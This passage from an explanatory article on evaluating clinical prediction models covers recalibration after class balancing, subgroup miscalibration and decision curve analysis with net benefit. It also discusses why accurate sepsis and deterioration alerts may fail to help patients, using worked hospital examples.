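|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original data | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| Random forest, class weights | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| BERT (a language model), original data | 0.743 | 0.970 |
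| BERT, class weights | 0.758 | 0.971 |
| BERT, oversampling | 0.780 | 0.953 |

The gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03 for BERT's F1. The largest gain came with a lower AUROC. Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether the predicted risks became less accurate.

Balancing did improve the ranking in a few cases. Carriero and colleagues found slightly higher AUROCs for random forests and support vector machines (models that look for a boundary between the two groups), mainly at the lowest event rate. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain in AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.91, when they used undersampling to predict low blood sugar in intensive care. However, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

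A developer with a complex model could reasonably try class weights or oversampling, and keep the result if it ranks new patients better. The developer would then need to correct the predicted risks before anyone used them. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues likewise argue that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves discrimination.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

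Recalibration adjusts a finished model's predicted risks without retraining it. When the error has a single known cause, such as balanced training data, the odds formula may be enough. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a correction of this kind and tests it on simulated patients and on data from a large stroke trial, where the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated.

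Otherwise, researchers estimate the correction from patients whose outcomes they know. They can fit the calibration intercept alone and add it to every patient's log-odds, which raises or lowers all the risks. They can also fit a slope, which spreads the risks out or draws them together. Fitting both is called logistic recalibration, and it is similar to Platt scaling in machine learning.

Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX:

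| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average calibration error (smoothed) | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Cancers flagged at the 10% threshold | 414 of 434 | 427 of 434 |
| Benign tumours flagged at the 10% threshold | 164 of 460 | 269 of 460 |

The correction was fitted and tested on the same 894 women, so the ratio and slope were bound to come out at 1. A fair test would need data from other women.

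Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. If a model separates events from non-events poorly, recalibration only moves its predicted risks closer to the event rate. If a model ranks patients at random, the best recalibration gives everyone the same predicted risk, the event rate of 1%.

Changing the intercept alone can't fix the spread of the predicted risks. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated all their models this way, and it left the calibration slopes unchanged. This matters after oversampling or SMOTE, which tended to make the risks too extreme as well as too high. Adjusting the slope as well still gives a straight-line correction on the log-odds scale, so it can't remove a bend in the calibration curve.

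### How many events recalibration needs

A correction based on few events may replace one error with another. For the invented model, standard formulas for logistic regression give these approximate margins when the risks are in fact correct:

| Events | Admissions at a 1% event rate | Predicted odds could be off by a factor of | 95% margin for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.6 | ±0.27 |
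| 100 | 10,000 | 1.2 | ±0.12 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.2 | ±0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 | ±0.04 |

With 20 events, a hospital recalibrating a model could easily raise or lower every patient's predicted odds by half when no change was needed. The calibration slope's margins of error would be wider for a weaker model, because its predicted risks are closer together, which makes it harder to estimate how the event rate rises with predicted risk.

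Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations to have at least 100 to 200 events for calibration measures and plots. If a hospital has fewer, adjusting only the intercept is safer than also estimating a slope, because it is less likely to fit chance patterns.

### Errors hidden within subgroups

A model can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated within subgroups. Suppose the invented model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 8%, and 80 of them deteriorate. The group includes 500 surgical patients, of whom 20 deteriorate (4%), and 500 medical patients, of whom 60 deteriorate (12%). The overall calibration plot has a point on the diagonal, but the predicted risk is twice the observed rate for surgical patients and a third too low for medical patients. Recalibrating on all 1,000 patients together would not change the predictions, because the overall predicted risk already matches the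 observed rate.

The AUROC within each group wouldn't reveal this either. If the model overestimated every surgical patient's odds by the same factor, their ranking would stay the same.

Researchers have to draw a separate calibration plot for each group that matters. Van Calster and colleagues do this for ADNEX with premenopausal and postmenopausal women, and recommend it for checking fairness to minority groups. They add that the groups can be defined by information the model doesn't use, since calibration errors often arise there.

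Calibration can't be measured precisely in small groups. In the earlier example, the patients with kidney disease had 50 events. Even if the model predicted exactly 50, the 95% interval for the O:E ratio would be about 0.76 to 1.3. This would rule out predicted risks that are wrong by a factor of two, but not by a fifth.

### After a move to another hospital

Suppose the invented group sells its model to a hospital where only 0.5% of admissions deteriorate, and scores have the same distribution as before among events and among non-events. The AUROC is still 0.93, but the odds of an event are half what they were, so the model's predicted odds are double what they should be for every patient. The calibration intercept is −0.70 and the O:E ratio is about 0.55. Subtracting 0.70 from every patient's predicted log-odds corrects this completely.

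A model's predicted risks may still be correct at a new hospital with a lower event rate. If the patients there are younger and have more normal vital signs, the model will already give them lower risks. Errors come from differences that the inputs don't capture, such as earlier treatment on the ward or another way of recording oxygen use. Comparing the two event rates doesn't distinguish these situations, so the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes among its own patients. It should repeat the check as patients and care change. ADNEX's underestimates appeared in women recruited up to 20 years after the first women in its training data.

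Van Calster and colleagues regard poor calibration as a sign that researchers don't yet understand the new setting well enough. Changing the intercept corrects the average risk but doesn't explain why it was wrong, and the unexplained cause may keep changing.

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a 1% event rate would have about 20 events in the model's first year, too few to tell whether the predicted odds were correct or 1.5 times too high. But if the developer had balanced the training data and forgotten to correct the risks, the hospital would notice within weeks, because the model would predict about 35 deteriorations a month and only one or two would occur.

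## Decision curves: whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm

Even when a patient's predicted risk of 10% is accurate, staff still have to decide whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on how much the action helps a patient who has the event and how much it harms one who doesn't. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this trade-off both to set the risk threshold for acting and to score the model.

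### From harms to a threshold

Each of the four kinds of result has some value to the patient, which we can call *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*:

| | Event | Non-event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *a* | *b* |
| Don't act | *c* | *d* |

For a patient with risk *p*, the expected value of acting is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the expected value of not acting is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Acting is therefore better when:

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

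Here *a* − *c* is the benefit of acting on a patient who has the event, and *d* − *b* is the harm of acting on one who doesn't. The right threshold *t* is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

*t* / (1 − *t*) = harm of an unnecessary action / benefit of a necessary one

At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so an unnecessary action does one ninth as much harm as a necessary one does good. If staff act on ten patients who each have a 10% risk, they will on average help one and act unnecessarily on nine, so the harm and benefit cancel out.

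*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a quality-of-life scale. A healthy person scores 100 if left alone and 96 after an unnecessary intervention. A person with the disease scores 34 if it is missed and 94 if it is found and treated. The benefit of treating the disease is therefore 60 points and the harm of an unnecessary intervention is 4, so the threshold for intervening is 4/(4 + 60), or 6.25%.

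People seldom have to name all four values, because the formula can also take the risk at which they would act and give the relative harm of the two kinds of error. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, describe a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

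### Net benefit

Compared with acting on no one, each true positive gains *a* − *c* and each false positive loses *d* − *b*. Adding these up, then dividing by the number of patients *N* and by *a* − *c*, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient assessed. Each false negative reduces net benefit because there is one fewer true positive to count, even though the formula has no separate term for false negatives.

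Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everyone includes every patient who will have the event but also every patient who won't, so at an event rate of *p* its net benefit is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Suppose the invented hospital group decides that 10% is the right threshold for its response to an alert, so nine false alerts cancel out one true one. Here are the results for 100,000 admissions, with the same two bell curves as before:

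| Policy | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts / 9 | Net benefit in true positives | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risks, flag at 10% | 473 | 1,408 | 156 | +317 | +0.003 |
| Current cut-off (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 800 | 9,900 | 1,100 | −300 | −0.003 |
| Risks inflated by balanced training, flag at 10% | 982 | 48,400 | 5,380 | −4,400 | −0.044 |
| Act on everyone | 1,000 | 99,000 | 11,000 | −10,000 | −0.1 |
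| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.93 in each of the first three rows. In the first, using the model does as much good as finding 317 patients who will deteriorate, with no false alerts. In the second, the group would do better to switch the model off. The third row shows the version trained on balanced data, which flags nearly half of all admissions when its predicted risks are left uncorrected.

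Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives two rules that make such results easier to check:

- A model beats acting on no one when its PPV is above the threshold.
- It beats acting on everyone when the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold.

The current cut-off fails the first test because its PPV of 7.5% is below the 10% threshold. If the predicted risks are correct and the cut-off is 10%, the PPV is 25%.

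A PPV above the threshold shows only that the alerts are worthwhile on average. At the current cut-off, the group gets about 12 false alerts for each true one. If it considered that ratio just acceptable, its threshold would be 7.5% and the net benefit of the alerts would be zero. Checking the patients with the highest predicted risks would be worthwhile, but patients near the cut-off have a risk of only 1.6%, or about 62 false alerts for each true one, and checking them would cancel out the benefit. Raising the cut-off to 7.5% would give a net benefit of 368 true positives.

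### Drawing the curve

A decision curve repeats this calculation for a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues set out the steps: choose a threshold, flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least that high, count the true and false positives, calculate the net benefit, and move on to the next threshold. The threshold determines both whom the model flags and how heavily each false positive counts.

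For the invented model with correct risks, the net benefit in true positives per 100,000 admissions is:

| Threshold | Use the model | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 934 | 901 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 802 | 503 | 0 |
| 1% | 712 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 602 | −1,020 | 0 |
| 5% | 440 | −4,210 | 0 |
| 10% | 317 | −10,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 202 | −23,750 | 0 |
| 50% | 73 | −98,000 | 0 |

A decision curve plots the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Acting on no one gives a flat line at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the event rate, crosses zero where the threshold equals the event rate, and then falls steeply. The model's curve starts at the same point as that line but falls much more slowly, staying above both alternatives. The plot should cover only thresholds that somebody might use, which are usually low for a rare event.

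The curve for the model with inflated risks is quite different, falling from a net benefit of about 134 at a threshold of 1% to about −580 at 2%.

Underestimating risk is less dangerous here. If the predicted risks are all too low but still in the right order, the model flags only patients whose real risk is above the threshold. It misses events it could have found, but its net benefit can't fall below zero. Hoessly explains that overestimated risks are most likely to make a model worse than acting on no one when the threshold is above the event rate, and that underestimated risks are most likely to make it worse than acting on everyone when the threshold is below the event rate. The threshold is usually above the event rate in ward alerts for rare events, and often below it in surgery for suspected cancer.

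*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models for men whose blood tests suggested prostate cancer. The models had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61, but neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, which few men would choose. The model with the higher AUROC was also miscalibrated.

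Two models with equal AUROCs can also have different net benefits. Both models offered to the hospital group earlier have an AUROC of 0.93, but the second ranks patients better at the top of the list. If the predicted risks are correct, its net benefit at a threshold of 10% is about 490 true positives per 100,000 admissions, compared with 317 for the first.

### Youden's index and fixed sensitivity

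Many studies choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this choice treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the event rate.

For the invented model, the index is highest at the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity are both 85.6%. A patient at that cut-off has a risk of 1%, the event rate, so choosing it makes sense only if a missed deterioration is 99 times as bad as a false alert. At an event rate of 10%, the same cut-off would imply a ratio of 9 to 1, which treats a false alert as 11 times as harmful relative to a missed deterioration. Sending a nurse to a patient who is fine doesn't become that much more harmful when deterioration is more common.

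Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. Across all encounters, the Youden method gave a cut-off score of 9, which flagged 21.2% of patients with a PPV of 11.4%. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it gave a cut-off of 18, which flagged 35.7% with a PPV of 19.5%. The second group was part of the first, so the method gave two different cut-offs for patients admitted from the emergency department.

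Requiring a fixed sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of events, causes a similar problem, because the number of false alerts for each true one then depends on the model and the event rate. The invented model reaches 90% sensitivity with a cut-off at a risk of 0.63%, where there are about 158 false alerts for each true one. At an event rate of 10%, there would be 14. A committee that chose 90% without looking at these figures might accept 14 but find 158 far too many.

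Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treat the Youden index as a measure of a model's accuracy rather than its usefulness. The index can describe how well two groups separate, but a hospital needs to justify its threshold by what happens to patients.

### Agreeing on a range of thresholds

Clinicians can usually suggest a threshold if asked about actions instead of probabilities. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* likewise suggests asking about common medical practice to get the exchange rate between harm and benefit.

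Patients and doctors will choose different risk thresholds, so the aim is to find a reasonable range. A man with young children may want any dangerous cancer found early, while an older man may be more worried about the biopsy. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. At 5%, surgeons would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At 40%, they would accept three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

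These ranges are judgements, and even the same researchers vary them. For aggressive prostate cancer, the 2019 guide describes any threshold above 20% as unreasonable, but the 2023 paper uses a range from 5% to 25%. A model's advantage may depend on where the range ends, which is worth checking.

Current practice can also help in choosing the range of thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues note that the range usually lies above the event rate if doctors would not act without a model, and below it if they would. The invented hospital group doesn't send a rapid response team to every admission, so its threshold for sending one is presumably above the event rate of 1%. The group would need a separate range for each action, with lower thresholds for a quick check by a nurse than for a transfer to intensive care, because the check does less harm.

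Researchers have to choose the range of threshold probabilities before they look at the decision curve. Vickers and colleagues describe a common mistake: researchers find that their model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40%, then advise patients to have treatment if their risk is above that level. The curve shows the thresholds at which a model is useful, but it doesn't show how bad a missed cancer is.

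If the model has the highest net benefit throughout the agreed range, nobody needs to choose a single threshold before adopting it. If it has the highest net benefit in only part of the range, the model is useful only in settings where people's preferences fall in that part.

### ADNEX and a sepsis model

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.443. Extensive surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428. Van Calster and colleagues found that the model had a higher net benefit than extensive surgery for everyone or for no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

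The difference in net benefit of 0.014 at the 10% threshold is easier to understand as operations avoided. When the usual policy is to act on everyone, you can multiply the difference by (1 − *t*) / *t*, which is 9 at this threshold, to get about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women. This figure accounts for missed cancers. The model spared 296 women with benign tumours but missed 20 cancers, and each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the net reduction is 116 operations among 894 women.

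Correcting the model's underestimated risks raised its net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444. The corrected model found 13 more cancers and sent 105 more women for unnecessary extensive surgery. At this threshold, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, so 13 cancers are worth 117 and the correction was just worthwhile. F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient don't include this 9-to-1 ratio, which is why both got worse.

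The sepsis model's decision curve was less encouraging. Dutta and colleagues plotted it for all three definitions of sepsis and found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false positives are given little weight. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so by Hoessly's first rule no cut-off could be worthwhile for an action justified only at a risk of 50% or more.

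Their published figures for the Sepsis-3 definition can be used to compare two cut-offs at different exchange rates. The Youden cut-off of 9 detected 82.4% of the 5,832 cases. The other cut-off detected 60%, with a PPV of about 20%.

| Threshold for acting | Unnecessary responses accepted per case | Net benefit at the Youden cut-off | Net benefit at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2,850 | 2,760 |
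| 10% | 9 | 670 | 1,940 |
| 20% | 4 | −4,490 | about 0 |

These are true positives among 198,494 encounters. If the response is a brief review and 19 unnecessary reviews per case are acceptable, the two cut-offs are about equally good. If only nine are acceptable, the higher cut-off is nearly three times as good, although it misses more sepsis. If only four are acceptable, the Youden cut-off does a great deal of harm.

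The table counts one result per encounter. Paging staff at every high score has a much lower PPV, so it is worthwhile only if staff would accept many more unnecessary calls per case.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, an August 2026 review of machine learning models for heart surgery, reports that published decision curves are still uncommon in that field. Researchers who compared the newer models with an established risk score on a large national database judged the gain in net benefit to be modest.

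### When is a small difference large enough?

Net benefit can't exceed the event rate, which is the net benefit of a perfect model that finds every event with no false alerts. For the invented hospital group, that maximum is 0.01. Its model's net benefit of 0.003 would appear as "0.00" if rounded to two decimal places, even though it is almost a third of the maximum.

Standardized net benefit divides net benefit by the event rate, so a perfect model always scores 1. The invented model scores 0.32 and ADNEX scores 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues note that some people find this convenient for comparing populations, while decision scientists object that the event rate is an important part of a model's usefulness. Standardizing stops readers from dismissing a result just because the event is rare, but for an event that affects one patient in 10,000, a score of 0.32 would be worth only three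 true positives per 100,000 patients.

The standardized figure also doesn't show how well the alternatives would do. ADNEX scores 0.91, but extensive surgery for every woman would score 0.88, so the model adds only 0.03.

In decision theory, the right choice is the option with the highest expected value, even if its advantage is small. This rule works if the calculation includes every harm and expense, but the basic net benefit formula leaves out those of running the model. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients you would be willing to assess with a perfect model to find one true case. They call one divided by that number the test harm and subtract it from the net benefit.

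For the hospital group, a net benefit of 317 per 100,000 means assessing about 315 admissions for each net true positive. If the group would accept up to 1,000 assessments per net true positive, the test harm is 100 per 100,000, which leaves a net benefit of 217. If it would accept only 300, perhaps because every assessment needs an extra blood test, the test harm is 333 and the model isn't worth using. Software that reads data already in the record may cost very little per patient, but the group would still have to pay for installation and maintenance.

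### Expected cost

Another way to include harms is to add up the costs of a model's errors:

expected cost = cost of a false negative × FN/*N* + cost of a false positive × FP/*N*

If a missed event has a cost of 9 and a false alarm a cost of 1, the invented model with correct risks has an expected cost of 0.062 when it flags at 10%, compared with 0.09 for acting on no one and 0.117 for the current cut-off. Net benefit ranks the three options in the same order because, for a given cut-off, it contains the same information as expected cost. It equals the event rate minus one-ninth of the expected cost.

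Net benefit and expected cost differ in how researchers choose the cut-off. For net benefit, they set it at the risk that matches the harms, such as 10%, and take the model's predicted risks at face value. For expected cost, they usually search the data for the cut-off with the lowest cost. The model with inflated risks would then do as well as the correct one, because researchers would choose a cut-off of about 92% for it, which corresponds to a real risk of 10%.

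Van Calster and colleagues found the same thing with ADNEX. Its lowest expected cost was 0.355, at a threshold of 6% predicted risk. After recalibration, the lowest expected cost was still 0.355, but at a threshold of 15%. A doctor who chose a 10% threshold because of a 9-to-1 ratio of harms would not have achieved the lowest expected cost with either version.

Expected cost therefore shows how well a model could do with the best cut-off, while net benefit better indicates what will happen if staff take the predicted risks at face value. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) suggest plotting both on the same decision curve, with an upper line for the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. For the model with inflated risks, the gap between the lines at a threshold of 10% would be about 4,700 true positives per 100,000 admissions,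 and recalibrating the existing model could close it.

Millard and colleagues also show that decision curves are closely related to Brier curves, a kind of cost curve in which the area under the curve is the Brier score. At any one threshold, the two curves favour the same model. But they scale the harms differently, so averaging each over many thresholds can favour different models. Millard and colleagues warn against comparing or averaging net benefit across thresholds without saying how much each threshold should count. Using the area under the decision curve as a summary would bring back the problem that Hand identified in the AUROC, where the weights come from the method instead of from a judgement about patients.

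### When staff or beds run out

The basic formula for net benefit assumes that someone can act on every flagged patient. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable with limited resources the realized net benefit. They consider a model for admission to intensive care when only three beds are free. Once those are full, further correct predictions add no benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then carries a higher penalty because it takes a bed from surgery.

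Suppose staff want to respond to all 1,881 patients in the invented group with a risk of 10% or more, but have time for only 1,000. If the alerts they respond to are effectively random, for example because they answer whichever comes first, the net benefit falls from 317 to about 168. If they respond to the 1,000 patients at highest risk, it falls only to about 288. Staff can't rank patients who haven't arrived yet, but raising the cut-off to about 17% would have much the same effect as choosing the 1,000 at highest risk.

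The weight on false positives should remain one-ninth in this calculation, because a staff shortage changes how many patients the staff can reach but not how much an unnecessary visit harms the patient. If answering the alert takes a nurse away from someone else who needs help, though, the group should include that harm when it sets the threshold.

Alert fatigue is harder to include in net benefit, which gives the thousandth false alert the same weight as the first. Staff who have answered hundreds of false alerts may respond more slowly to the next alert, even when it is true. If they ignored half of all alerts at random, the net benefit would halve and keep its sign. It would be worse if they also began to ignore other alarms, because that would harm patients who don't appear in the model's results. A hospital can raise the threshold to allow for alert fatigue, but it can't work out how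 far from the validation data. The number of alerts per shift should therefore appear beside the decision curve.

### Patients with different stakes

A single curve for the whole population can hide a group for whom the model is the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues constructed an example with two groups of equal size, where half the people in each group have a disease. The first group, from the quality-of-life example above, has a benefit of 60 and a harm of 4. The second has a benefit of 45 and a harm of 3, so both groups have a threshold of 6.25%.

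The model detects 90% of the disease in the first group and 98% in the second, with a specificity of 98% in both. Compared with treating everyone, it has a lower net benefit in the first group and a higher one in the second. Across both groups, its net benefit is 0.4693, slightly above the 0.4667 for treating everyone. But treating everyone gives a slightly better average quality of life. The net benefit formula counts each true positive as one unit, although a true positive is worth 60 points in the first group and only 45 in the second.

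The difference in quality of life is very small in this example, and the better policy is to use the model only in the second group. Drawing a separate curve for each group, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a warning check, would reveal this. They also cite the opposing view of Vickers and others that evidence for treating groups differently should be compelling, because subgroups often contain few data. Rare events make the data scarcer still. The hospital group's 5,000 patients with kidney disease had only 50 events, so their curve could easily differ from the overall one by chance.

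### Does net benefit need a confidence interval?

In a study of 2,000 admissions at a 1% event rate, the invented model would detect about nine events at the 10% threshold. The 95% interval for its net benefit would be roughly 10 to 620 true positives per 100,000 admissions. In a study of 100,000 admissions, the interval would narrow to about 270 to 360.

Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring a statistically significant net benefit. They compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes to the station. If one gets you there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, you should take the first, even though the difference isn't significant, because you have to take one of them.

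They also show how many patients a study would need to meet a significance rule. In their example, 25% of men who have a biopsy turn out to have aggressive prostate cancer, and a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.76 would avoid nine biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%. A study of 600 men would not show a significant advantage over biopsying everyone at that threshold, and would have to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of doing so. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 men would be too few.

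Kathleen Kerr and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, reply that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, particularly when the current policy is to act on no one. That is usually the policy when a hospital is considering a new ward alert, and the bus comparison fits this case badly. A doctor with a patient in the room has to decide now, but the hospital can run the model silently for another six months. Installing the alert also costs money and changes how people work. Vickers and colleagues accepted in 2008 that clinicians may want more certainty before they replace a well-accepted practice.

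The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the 2023 paper recommends further research when the interval includes a real possibility of harm. It suggests reporting the probability that the model is the best option, or estimating how much more data would improve decisions. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) similarly says that it may be desirable to collect more data before changing practice if the net benefit is too uncertain or the new strategy is probably worse.

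Any confidence interval should be for the difference in net benefit between two policies. The 95% interval for ADNEX's net benefit ran from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating extensively on everyone. That overlap is of little use in judging which policy is better, because a sample that happens to contain fewer cancers lowers both net benefits.

Even if we accept the argument against significance tests, a decision curve is worth reading only if it comes from patients whose data were not used to build the model, or if the researchers have corrected it for overfitting. Vickers and colleagues point out that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers, in 500 patients with a 10% event rate, will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70 when tested on those same patients. Its decision curve can look favourable too.

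### If acting works less well than expected

The benefit of a true positive depends on the treatment that follows. In the 2019 guide's example, 1% of the people who take a drug have a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worthwhile only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%.

A threshold of 10% for ward alerts therefore depends on a guess about how much the response helps. If it helps only half as much as the hospital group assumed, each true alert does half as much good, while each false alert does the same harm. Net benefit then falls by three-quarters, from 317 to about 80 in the original units. If the response achieves less than a third of what the group expected, the alerts do more harm than good, even if the AUROC is 0.93 and the predicted risks are correct. A decision curve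 can't reveal this because its calculation assumes a size for the benefit of acting. Testing that assumption takes a trial or another comparison of patients' outcomes.

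## Why an accurate model may fail to help patients

An alert helps a patient only if four things happen in turn. It has to come while there is still something to change, someone has to see it, that person has to do something they would not have done anyway, and the new action has to work. The losses multiply. Suppose that half of the invented model's 800 true alerts come early enough, staff see 70% of those in time, the alert changes care for half of the patients they see, and the change prevents deterioration in one patient out of five:

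800 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 28

The model finds 80% of the 1,000 events, but the hospital group prevents only 28 (2.8%). The group would prevent 35 if the model found every event, and 56 if staff instead changed care every time they saw a true alert.

### Where the chain breaks

An accurate model may not help patients whom doctors are already treating. In the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, most of the sepsis patients the model flagged had already received timely antibiotics.

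The second breaks when staff stop looking at the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The response was very different for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) tested in two emergency departments in San Diego, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. COMPOSER gives no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alarms. Its alerts went to nurses because an alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, and a doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month and closed only about 6% of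 them without giving a response.

A warning may not help patients even when staff see it. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which a commercial system displayed each patient's risk over time but required no response. Patients' outcomes did not improve. Possible reasons include the lack of a required response, the pandemic, and the model itself, which had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.73 in development.

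Finally, staff may follow a protocol more closely without patients doing better. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomized 66 emergency doctors either to get feedback from a language model on whether they had met the SEP-1 standard for sepsis care or to carry on as usual. Compliance was 83% with feedback and 70% without, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly. The biggest gain was in a fluid requirement that depends heavily on documentation, so part of the improvement may have been better documentation. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a real effect on deaths.

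### High risk and high benefit

The benefit of a treatment is the patient's risk without it minus the risk with it. A prediction model usually estimates only the risk that similar patients had under whatever care they received. Staff who use this estimate to decide whom to treat can therefore miss the patients who would benefit most, even if the estimate is exactly right.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two groups of 100 ward patients for early transfer to intensive care:

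| Patients | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death with early transfer | Deaths prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer and failing organs | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Early pneumonia | 15% | 9% | 6 |

A perfect ranking by risk puts the first group at the top, and a hospital that followed it would prevent two deaths instead of six.

Patients like the first group are common enough that researchers often leave them out. Boussina and colleagues excluded 123 people who had moved to comfort care before their sepsis began. A large trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia, described below, excluded 2,323 of 62,378 admissions that lacked a commitment to full life support. If a hospital doesn't make the same exclusions, its model will keep raising alerts about people for whom staff have already agreed not to escalate care.

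Risk is a better guide to who will benefit most when a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by 4 percentage points but a 2% risk by only 0.4 points. It is sometimes reasonable to assume that the proportion is the same for everyone, but the model's AUROC provides no evidence for this.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) recommends models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or the effect of the treatment itself. These models need much better data, either from large randomized trials with detailed records of each patient or from observational records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome.

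### Harmful self-fulfilling predictions

Doctors sometimes use a prediction to decide whom not to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients who, according to a model, will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most.

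In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them live six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them live six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model was trained on past patients, who all got radiotherapy, so it predicts six-month survival of 70% for the first group and 40% for the second.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | Total alive | AUROC |
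|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Only those predicted to live longest | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Only those with fast-growing tumours | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |

When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model orders 4,200 of the 9,900 pairs correctly (70 × 60) and ties 4,500, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. Under the new policy, it orders 5,600 pairs correctly and ties 3,700, which gives 0.75.

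Twenty more people die within six months, and the model now looks better than it did before anyone used it. The policy in the last row would have spared 100 people the side effects without causing any more deaths, and the AUROC would not have changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.

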